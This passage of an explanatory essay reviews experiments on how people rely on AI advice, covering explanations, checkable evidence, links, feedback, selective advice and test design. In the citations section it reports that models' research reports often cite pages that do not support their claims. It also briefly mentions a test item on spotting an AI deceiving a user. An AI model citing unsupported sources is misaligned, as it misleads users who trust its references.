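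Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation than those without, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. They also made better decisions than those without AI, whether or not they saw a rationale. Adding a rationale made them comply more but did not improve their decisions further. Evaluators tended to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the criteria, and Lane and colleagues suggest that they used a rationale's coherence as a shortcut.

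Rationales also seemed to lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. An evaluator's own knowledge should matter most for these ideas, because a model has few precedents to draw on. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on the research, describes the evaluators as experienced and says the AI persuaded them to pass up promising proposals. Its headline goes further than the overall result, in which rationales left quality unchanged.

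The experiment did not control what information evaluators had that the AI lacked, so it can't show that rationales made evaluators rely less on their private information. But it does make the hiring result harder to dismiss as a product of an artificial task, because evaluators followed the AI more often without making better decisions, as one would expect if reasons persuade people without informing them.

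Both experiments tested one-way advice. A hiring participant could overrule the AI, but could not tell it that the candidate had an excellent personality fit and ask for a new recommendation, as a chatbot user can. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people who had two-way exchanges with an AI improved by 16 to 24 percentage points, and gained even on problems the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the cases it got wrong. The two datasets also differ in other ways, which may explain the contrast.

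No published study has compared reading an AI's reasoning with correcting it among people who hold private information. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) describes a related planned study that will compare ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning, and a workspace where users can trace and revise earlier assumptions. The study will count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. With such a workspace, a manager could add the personality fit to the model's premises instead of weighing it against a finished argument that ignores it.

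## Showing evidence that a person can check

For some questions, a display can include evidence that settles whether the AI's answer is right, which nothing on the screen in the hiring experiment could do. If an AI reads a supplier's contract and reports that deliveries take ten days, it can show the relevant clause next to its answer, so a buyer can check the answer by reading one sentence instead of forty pages.

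*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. An accurate account of how a model works can still leave people unable to check its answer, as the formula for apartment prices did. Checking also has to take less effort than working out the answer. Otherwise, people may as well do the work themselves, or they may accept the answer without checking it.

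When checking is easy, even a poor AI can help. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person labels images with one of 1,000 labels and is right 80% of the time, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell whether the AI's label is right, she can accept the right ones and label the other images herself:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

The same type of display can let a person check one answer but not another. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. But highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

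Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. They classify the explanations in five of these as checkable, and all five showed complementarity. Three others also showed it, but in those cases people did just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The remaining 21 did not show complementarity. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known. They count a written rationale for questions about long documents as uncheckable in one study, and an interactive rationale for a similar task as checkable in another. Their table is a good reason to test the hypothesis independently.

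### What made checking easier in a maze

In an older set of experiments, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposed that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, similar to the accuracy of people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

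- Drawing the route on the maze reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but made no detectable difference in small or medium ones.
- Giving the route in words ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than drawing it, and helped no more than showing only the suggested exit.
- Colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall eliminated over-reliance, though only 15 people saw this version.
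- Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

These results support the idea that people weigh effort against benefit, but mazes are an unusually favorable test of it. The explanations had a visible flaw whenever the answer was wrong and only then, which is rarely true of real explanations. A system that could mark in blue where its route became illegal could also look for another route instead of showing the flawed one.

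### When skipping the check is reasonable

A person may have good reason not to check an answer even when she can. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss if nobody notices it, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose buyers at a chain of shops ask an AI about suppliers' contracts, and the AI is wrong 2% of the time. Checking an answer takes three minutes and reveals 90% of errors. An unnoticed error creates an hour of extra work for the buyer and another five hours for her colleagues. On average, a check saves the buyer 0.02 × 0.9 × 60 = 1.1 minutes, so it isn't worth three minutes of her time, but it saves the chain as a whole 6.5 minutes.

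Buyers who never check save 50 hours over 1,000 answers, but they miss 18 errors that they would have caught by checking. Those errors take up 18 hours of the buyers' time and 90 hours of their colleagues' time. Together, the buyers and their colleagues lose a net 58 hours, even though the buyers themselves save 32.

| AI's error rate | Average time a check saves the buyer | Average time it saves the whole chain |
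|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 minutes | 32.4 minutes |
| 2% | 1.1 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 0.5% | 0.3 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

If a check takes three minutes, the buyer gains from it only at an error rate of 10%, while the chain also gains at 2%. A link that opens the contract at the right clause might reduce the time to 30 seconds. The buyer would then gain from checking at 2% as well, and the chain would gain at all three rates. But if the AI's error rate fell to 0.5%, the buyer would again have little reason to check.

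The chain could make checking easier, give her more of a stake in the result, or use calibrated confidence figures to direct her to the answers most likely to be wrong. Telling her that the AI makes mistakes would not help, since she may already know exactly how often it does.

### Links and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots often support an answer with both an explanation and links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered it correctly. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, but participants did not know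 this and received no feedback. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate.

| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links without explanations raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise could be due to chance, but links clearly affected agreement with right answers differently from agreement with wrong ones.

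Whether adding an explanation to the links helps depends on the AI's accuracy. With both, people accepted 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers than with links alone, but also 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. If those effects stayed the same for other AIs, links alone would give better results only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time.

Even with links alone, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they had not. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of this difference may be because those who did were already more careful or doubtful.

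People could check some wrong answers from the explanation alone, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so some of this difference may be due to the questions themselves. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

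People still accepted most of these answers, although they could have noticed the contradiction by comparing statements in the same paragraph. Making answers easy to check is therefore not enough if people don't think to check them, so some designs make users form their own answer first.

### Evidence on the same screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence in the same window as the AI's answer, so people didn't have to leave what they were doing to follow a link. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with two documents that opened with a click. Participants could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

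All three groups saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was. Two of them also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Both kinds of explanation referred to specific passages in the documents.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
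| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People in all three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The differences between the groups in the first two rows could be due to chance. Only three of the 208 participants opened no evidence, a far smaller share than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Putting the documents one click away probably led more people to open them, although the tasks also differed.

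Every participant could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions. Participants also gave up nothing by asking for more research, whereas in a newsroom that research would take someone's time. The clearest result is that people will open evidence when it is easy to reach, but open less of it when they also have an explanation to read.

Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to judge reliability anyway, and took statistics in a document as a sign that it came from a good source. A display should therefore name its sources, so that people don't have to guess how reliable a document is from its style.

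### When the parts of a system agree

Some displays seem to offer evidence but give people nothing to check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested one such display with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI was multi-modal, meaning it used more than one type of data, here photographs and specifications. Everyone saw these data and the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw the separate verdicts it reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

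The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. People therefore had no reason to trust the AI more when the separate verdicts agreed.

| Separate verdicts | Followed right advice, verdicts hidden | Followed right advice, verdicts shown | Followed wrong advice, verdicts hidden | Followed wrong advice, verdicts shown |
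|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Showing people the separate verdicts made them follow the overall verdict more when the separate verdicts agreed, even if the overall verdict was wrong, but made almost no difference when they disagreed. Mishra and colleagues connect this to Fok and Weld's argument, because the separate verdicts described how the system had reached its answer but added no facts about the car.

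Participants could not have known that agreement among the verdicts meant nothing here, and in many real systems it may mean something. But one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, produced all the verdicts, so the same mistaken belief about car prices could have affected each of them. Anyone who counted them as independent opinions made the error called correlation neglect.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they disagree and explaining what the disagreement implies about reliability, but they did not test this. In their experiment, neither agreement nor disagreement was informative, so participants were right not to react to disagreement. Participants might have reacted to a warning that did predict errors, especially if they could have learned from feedback that it did.

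### Citations that do not support the claim

Kim and colleagues used links to good sources, but a real system may cite a page that does not support its answer. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues checked citations in research reports written by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A reader who checks only that the link opens and the title looks relevant would miss most of these failures.

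More searching made the problem worse. As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better.

The method may also exaggerate the problem, because Onweller and colleagues used a model to judge whether sources supported the claims, and assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark with better results, in which sources supported between 78% and 94% of the claims.

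Invented sources are now a much smaller problem in some fields. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested AI agents on biomedical questions, found that only 0.7% of 4,863 citations were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim they were cited for. An AI judged support from titles and abstracts alone, so it may have missed support in the full text. Still, an automatic test that only confirms a source exists would catch very few of the bad citations.

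A display can make the remaining failures easier to find by quoting the passage meant to support each claim and linking to it in the source. The reader can then compare the claim with the passage instead of searching a long document. Software should copy the quotation directly from the source, because a model that generates the quotation could get it wrong.

### Evidence chosen by the same model

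Accurate citations can still mislead if the model cites only the evidence that supports its answer. Suppose the forecast of 100 bottles comes with sales records for three similar products, which sold 95, 100 and 105. The manager checks the records and finds them accurate. But if ten other similar products sold about 160 each, the three records are poor support for the forecast, and she can't discover this by checking them.

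Warren and colleagues warn that selective evidence could be highly persuasive, especially when the documents are long. A developer can reduce the risk by setting a rule in advance, such as always showing the three products closest in price and past sales. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on AI research agents, recommends linking each important claim to specific evidence and showing contradictions. The manager would then see the products that sold 160 as well as those that sold 100.

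### Answers that nobody can check yet

The manager can't verify a sales forecast until the week is over. She can check whether the model has the right price and the right sales figure for last week, and an error in either would be a good reason to adjust the forecast. But even if every input is correct, the shop could still sell 160 bottles. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether someone will reoffend, which depends partly on events that neither the person deciding nor the model can predict.

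Links to the data behind a forecast should be labeled with what the manager can check, for example "Check that these prices are current". A label such as "Verified by sales data" would suggest that the records confirm the forecast, but they show only what the shop sold in the past.

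## What to change when a display is not enough

Even when a shop describes its forecast perfectly, its manager may order 100 bottles without thinking, or stick to her own 160 every time. The shop can change when she sees the forecast, what she learns afterwards, who works out the final number, or whether she sees the forecast at all. Which change helps depends on what she is doing wrong, and each has a drawback.

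### Asking people to think before they accept

Some people accept advice without considering it. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts them, such as asking them to give their own answer before they see the AI's, or to explain why the AI might be wrong. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Doctors, for example, may have to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

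Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in a 2021 experiment. Their designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. Showing arguments for and against an answer is also meant to make people think, but its results are uncertain, as described earlier.

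Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's is the easiest of these steps to add, but it doesn't prevent over-reliance. The medical students in Wuhan had already divided their points among the drugs when they saw GPT-4o's advice, and they still moved too far towards its wrong answers. They might have moved further without that step, but the experiment didn't test this.

Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of the cases where it and the user disagree. Right advice is then four times as common as wrong advice in those cases, so a forcing step improves accuracy only if it lowers acceptance of wrong advice by more than four percentage points for every point it lowers acceptance of right advice.

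A trivia tournament illustrates how this might happen. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded teams drawn from 23 experienced players, who always agreed on an answer before they saw suggestions from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a right suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. But when one of the AI systems repeated a team's wrong answer, the teams missed 64.5% of their opportunities to benefit. The players seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation that they were right. Because every team answered first, the tournament can't show whether they would have done better by seeing the suggestions straight away.

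### Teaching people how good they and the AI are

A manager who thinks hard about every forecast can still make bad decisions if she misjudges how accurate it is. One remedy is outcome feedback, which means telling her what happened after each decision.

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared feedback with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Some also saw a bar chart of the inputs that mattered most, either to the model's predictions in general or to its prediction for that couple. Some learned the real outcome after each final prediction. The table shows how much the average error fell once people had the AI's prediction.

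| Shown with the prediction | Fall in error without feedback | Fall in error with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Inputs that mattered in general | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Inputs that mattered for this couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

With feedback, people gave the advice more weight in both experiments, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations, but feedback reduced error significantly in only one. Explanations had no detectable effect on error in either experiment, with or without feedback.

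Feedback probably did not teach people which predictions to follow. Among those who saw no explanation, the AI improved 57% of predictions whether or not people got feedback. With feedback, the improvements were larger on average (43% instead of 31%), but the predictions that got worse also got worse by more (72% instead of 62%). Feedback seems to have made people follow the AI more in general, which helped because the AI was more accurate than they were.

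People also react to single outcomes, which are poor evidence. When following the AI had made a prediction worse, participants relied on it less for the next couple of predictions, but even perfectly calibrated 80% forecasts are wrong one time in five. The trivia players, who could silence an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly, judged it mainly by its recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by silencing AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, but 73% of those decisions came later than ideal.

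A running record of results would be a steadier guide than single outcomes, but it takes a while to build. If a manager overrides the forecast once a week, she needs about 96 overrides, or nearly two years, to know to within ten percentage points how often her changes help. In other jobs the outcome comes too late or not at all. For example, a firm does not find out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

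People also misjudge themselves. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) had 732 people estimate the chance that the person in each of 160 photos was over 21. About two-thirds saw an AI's estimate for half of the photos. The AI was better than 94% of people working alone, and participants knew that it was better than the average person but worse than the best. Seeing its estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who saw them would have done better by copying them.

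Caplin and colleagues used the photos without AI help to measure how well people knew their own ability, by comparing their average confidence with the share they got right. Almost 80% of people were overconfident. The regression results imply these gains from the AI for people one standard deviation above or below average:

| | Knows own ability well | Knows own ability poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
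| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People with low ability can gain the most from the AI, but only if they let it correct them. Overconfident people did worse mainly on photos where the AI was right, and underconfident people on photos where it was wrong. This fits the fact-checking experiments, where people lost far more accuracy by being overconfident in their own evidence than by undervaluing the AI's.

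Caplin and colleagues measured self-knowledge but did not try to change it, so people who know their own ability may have benefited for some other reason. They cite earlier studies in which training, sometimes lasting less than an hour, made people's confidence more accurate. Whether such training improves decisions made with an AI is an open question. An organisation could easily try it, starting by showing staff how often they had been right when they said they were sure.

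### Letting the algorithm combine the information

Even if the manager knows how good the forecast is, she may combine it badly with her own information. The shop can instead collect that information and have the algorithm calculate the final number.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* is about this arrangement. Its adjustment question, which asks how far the algorithm should change its forecast to reflect what the person knows, produces an input for the algorithm and not a final decision. The algorithm can then learn from past cases how much of each adjustment to use:

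final forecast = model's forecast + k × stated adjustment

Suppose the manager knows about spreading videos, and the right adjustment is +30 bottles in half of all weeks and −30 in the rest. She gets the direction right on average, but her numbers contain random errors as large as the effect itself. The right adjustments have a variance of 900 and her errors add another 900, so the best k is

900 / (900 + 900) = 0.5

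| Use of her adjustment | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 900 |
| Apply it in full | 900 |
| Apply half | 450 |

If she makes her own adjustments, the shop gains nothing from her knowledge. If the algorithm halves her adjustments, the error from the missing information also falls by half. The third experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* left the adjustment to the person, which is simpler, but any error in the size of her adjustment goes directly into the order.

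This method depends on the future resembling the past. A shop that knows videos matter can also add a tick box for them, so that the model learns their effect from the data and the manager only has to report when there is one. But the shop can only add boxes for events it has thought of. If the council closes the road outside for a week, the model has no field for the closure and no past closures from which to learn its effect on sales.

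The adjustment question works better, because the manager can express any news as a number. But the algorithm learned k from her adjustments for videos, so if she correctly works out that the closure will reduce sales by 50, the algorithm will subtract only 25. Private information is often valuable because it is unusual, so the shop needs a way for her to mark a case as exceptional and set the number herself.

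She may also start doubling her adjustments once she notices that the system halves them, and k will then be wrong until the algorithm relearns it. She loses the final say too, though for a high-risk use such as recruitment, the AI Act would still require that someone be able to override the result.

### Giving advice only when it should help

Sometimes people do better without the advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated the risk that a defendant, if released before trial, would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Participants made an estimate, saw an algorithm's, and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases the person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those, or more than one in ten of all cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate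 led the person to make theirs worse.

Noti and Chen trained a second model to predict when the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than the person's. In a new experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants. Some workers saw the algorithm's estimate only when the second model predicted it would be more accurate than their own, which happened in 37% of cases. In the other cases, their first estimate was final.

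In the table, the score is 1 minus the average squared error. A false alarm is a risk estimate above 30% for a defendant who kept to the terms of release, and a miss is an estimate of 30% or less for one who did not.

| When people saw the advice | Weight on advice | Score | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always, after a first estimate | 0.32 | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
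| In cases chosen at random | 0.77 | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.81 | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it really was better | 0.79 | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

People paid much more attention to advice when they did not always get it. Among people shown advice at random, those who happened to see it less often followed it more closely, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Selective advice also seems to have preserved a kind of estimate that people made well on their own. Without advice, people gave 10.5% of defendants a risk of zero, and those estimates were more accurate than their other ones. The algorithm never gave a zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving zeros, while people with selective advice continued to give them.

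The gain in accuracy is less impressive. About a third of the defendants broke the terms of their release, so someone who gave every defendant a 30% risk would score about 0.78, the same as people with selective advice. The algorithm alone scored 0.80. People with selective advice did beat the algorithm on average absolute error, which Noti and Chen also report, but that measure favours low estimates so strongly that giving every defendant a risk of zero would beat every group in the table.

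The second model probably pushed estimates down too. About two-thirds of defendants kept to the terms, and for them the lower of two estimates is always closer to the truth. A model trained to pick the closer estimate will therefore tend to show the advice when it is lower than the person's estimate and withhold it when it is higher. That would explain the last two columns. Compared with always showing the advice, selective advice would mean about 102 fewer false alarms but about 31 more misses per 1,000 defendants. If a miss is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, selective advice does more harm than good here.

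### Designing recommendations around what people know

An organisation can also change the advice itself. The advice that is most accurate on its own is not always the most useful to someone who sometimes overrides it.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 people in a hiring game with 25 applicants. Participants knew whether each applicant wanted a job in engineering, sales or communications. The algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Every engineering applicant was a good hire, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

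The most accurate algorithm recommended hiring type E applicants because enough of them were good. But engineers raised the share of good applicants, and participants already knew to hire engineers. For the other two jobs, where participants needed help, most type E applicants were bad. A redesigned algorithm therefore advised against hiring type E and relied on participants to overrule it for engineers.

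People made the right decision 69.5% of the time without recommendations, 76.2% with the most accurate algorithm, and 81.6% with the redesigned one. The redesign achieved complementarity, because decisions based on only the person's information or only the algorithm's could have been right at most 76% of the time. Two other versions gave no recommendation for the personality types where the person's own information was a better guide. People using those versions were right 78.8% and 80.1% of the time, so withholding some recommendations also helped, but no more than the simpler redesign did.

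The redesigned advice works only if people overrule it in the right cases. A new recruit who always followed it could do no better than with the ordinary version, and would probably do worse. Participants read an explanation of how their algorithm made its recommendations, but 39% of those who had an algorithm got at least one question about it wrong. The benefits were clearer among people who answered every question correctly, and largely undetectable among the rest.

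McLaughlin and Spiess also knew exactly what their participants knew, which is rare in real organisations. Without that knowledge, they propose that the developer look through past decisions made without AI, find the kinds of case that people often get wrong, and recommend the alternative in those cases. This assumes that people are more willing to take advice where they are usually wrong. The radiologists who read knee scans were only slightly more willing, since they usually kept their own answers whether these were right or wrong.

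### Giving people part of the question

People can also work on part of a problem without seeing the AI's answer to the whole. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with questions ranging from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. They chose 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others saw the question divided into subtasks and answered those the model was unsure about. The model then assembled a final answer.

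| | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People who saw the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People who answered subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing the top two answers helped people by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the 5.3-point gain could be due to chance, and people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the answers caused over-reliance. But those who saw the answers did no worse on these questions than people working alone, so there is stronger evidence that the answers failed to help them catch the model's errors than that the answers misled them.

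Subtasks avoided the difference between right and wrong answers, but produced no significant gain in either case. The experiment also does not show what happens when people see no AI answers at all. The paper says in places that people did not see the model's answers to the subtasks, but it describes a screen with a proposed answer next to each one.

A large part of the problem was how the model divided the questions. Given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving a user about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening and none about deception. Every final answer to the deception questions was wrong. On the other questions, subtasks raised accuracy from about 25% to 31%, compared with 33% for the top two answers. A person should probably check that the subtasks together cover the original question before anyone answers them.

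### Objections to withholding information

Several of these remedies withhold information from the user, at least for a while. The argument for this is that a bad decision often harms someone other than the user. A defendant has more at stake in an accurate decision than a judge has in seeing every risk score. People who always see the scores can also lose the judgment that made them worth consulting.

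A judge could still object that nobody else should choose which evidence she sees, because whoever controls the advice can steer her decision. Noti and Chen acknowledge this danger, and kept the algorithm that estimates risk separate from the model that chooses when to show the estimate, so that nobody could train the estimates to influence people. But their results suggest that this safeguard is limited, because the selection can favour low estimates even when no estimate is distorted. Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about takes away more control, since the person then has no say in them.

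It also becomes harder to hold anyone accountable. Suppose an algorithm rates a defendant as dangerous, the system withholds the rating because it predicts the judge will decide better alone, and the defendant attacks someone after release. The judge can say she never saw the warning, and the developer can say the judge made the decision.

The right to reasons belongs mainly to the person the decision affects. A rejected applicant who wants to contest the outcome needs to know the grounds for it, even if those grounds would not have helped the recruiter. Ahn and colleagues point out that explanations can help meet legal requirements of this kind and reveal unfair models. There are therefore reasons to keep explanations on file even if an experiment finds that they do not improve users' decisions.

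Delaying information avoids most of these problems. The system can ask for a first estimate before showing the advice. It can also record what it showed and when, give the reasons to anyone the decision affects, and tell users the rule it uses to offer or withhold advice. The participants in McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment knew how their recommendations worked, so advice designed around people's responses does not have to be secret.

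Selective advice is harder to reconcile with openness. If the judge can open the withheld score, she may do so every time, and the benefit of withholding it could disappear. If she can't, she may guess at why it is missing, for instance that the system rated the defendant low-risk. A judge could act on that guess, unlike the online workers, whose first estimate was final when no advice appeared. An organisation that wants to hide advice completely should first show that this improves its own staff's decisions. It should also count each kind of error separately, because the more harmful kind can increase without showing up in an average.

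## Testing a display before relying on it

A display that helped factory workers may do nothing for a shop manager, so an organisation should test it on its own decisions and, if it can, on its own staff. The test has six steps:

1. Write down the decision, the possible answers and the cost of each kind of error.
2. Collect past cases with known outcomes and count how often the AI alone gets them right.
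3. Assign people at random to decide alone, with the AI's answer, or with the AI's answer and the display.
4. Record a first judgement before people see the AI's answer, unless this would change how they work.
5. Score the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong.
6. Combine the scores, using the costs from step 1 and the AI's error rate in real use.

Testers can easily leave out the group that sees only the AI's answer, but without that group they credit the display with whatever the answer contributes. In Haag's meta-analysis, most of the benefit came from the predictions, not the explanations.

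The test can include another group that sees a placebo display. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Most of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted.

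### Fixing the decision first

Taking an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain is sensible, even if the day stays dry. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers should compare a person's decision with the best one they could have made from the information provided. Participants therefore need to know how the researchers will score them, and enough about the AI and the cases to work out which decision is best.

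Few experiments meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information to decide well in at least one condition.

An organisation that only wants to choose between two displays can be less strict. If its staff don't normally know the AI's accuracy, telling them in the test could make the results less realistic. But it should always tell them which errors matter most. Otherwise some will try to avoid false alarms and others misses, and the results will partly reflect their guesses about which matter more.

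### Whether to ask for a first judgement

Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice shows whether the advice changed their minds, but it can also change how they respond to the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings with the image, and others had to give a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, rarely changed their minds, and found the AI less useful.

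*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar effect in two experiments on legal judgements. When the AI was wrong, people who had judged the case before seeing its assessment were more accurate than people who judged it afterwards.

If staff will see the AI's answer straight away at work, a test that asks for their own judgement first will tend to understate how closely they follow the AI. The organisation can instead have people judge all the cases alone in an earlier session, though they may remember some of their answers. It can also use the group without AI to estimate how the others would have answered without it.

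Researchers who write the advice themselves can separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the question. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes an experiment with 240 trainee teachers that used two versions of the same 12 questions. Each version gave good recommendations for six questions and misleading ones for the other six, and the two sets of six were swapped between versions. This design fairly tests whether people can spot bad advice. To predict results at work, however, an organisation should use the AI's real errors, which may well fall on the hardest cases.

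### One test, three verdicts

In this invented example, an AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Without a display, people accept 85% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. With the display, they accept 93% of the right advice and 62% of the wrong advice. People who reject right advice always answer wrongly, and people who reject wrong advice find the right answer 60% of the time.

| | AI's answer only | Answer and display |
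|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (of 800) | 680 | 744 |
| Rejected right advice and answered wrongly | 120 | 56 |
| Accepted wrong advice (of 200) | 100 | 124 |
| Rejected wrong advice and answered correctly | 60 | 46 |
| Rejected wrong advice but still answered wrongly | 40 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 79.0% |

One evaluator recommends the display because it raises accuracy by five percentage points. Another, who is responsible for safety, recommends against it because people now correct only 46 of the AI's errors instead of 60. A third recommends letting the AI decide because it scores 80% on its own.

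All three have counted correctly, and any of them could be right, depending on the cost of each error. Suppose again that an error costs 1 in a case where the AI was right and k in a case where it was wrong. Using unrounded counts, the total costs are then:

AI alone: 200k

AI's answer only: 120 + 140k

Answer and display: 56 + 154.4k

| k | AI alone | AI's answer only | Answer and display |
|---|---|---|---|
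| 1 | 200 | 260 | 210 |
| 3 | 600 | 540 | 519 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 960 | 982 |

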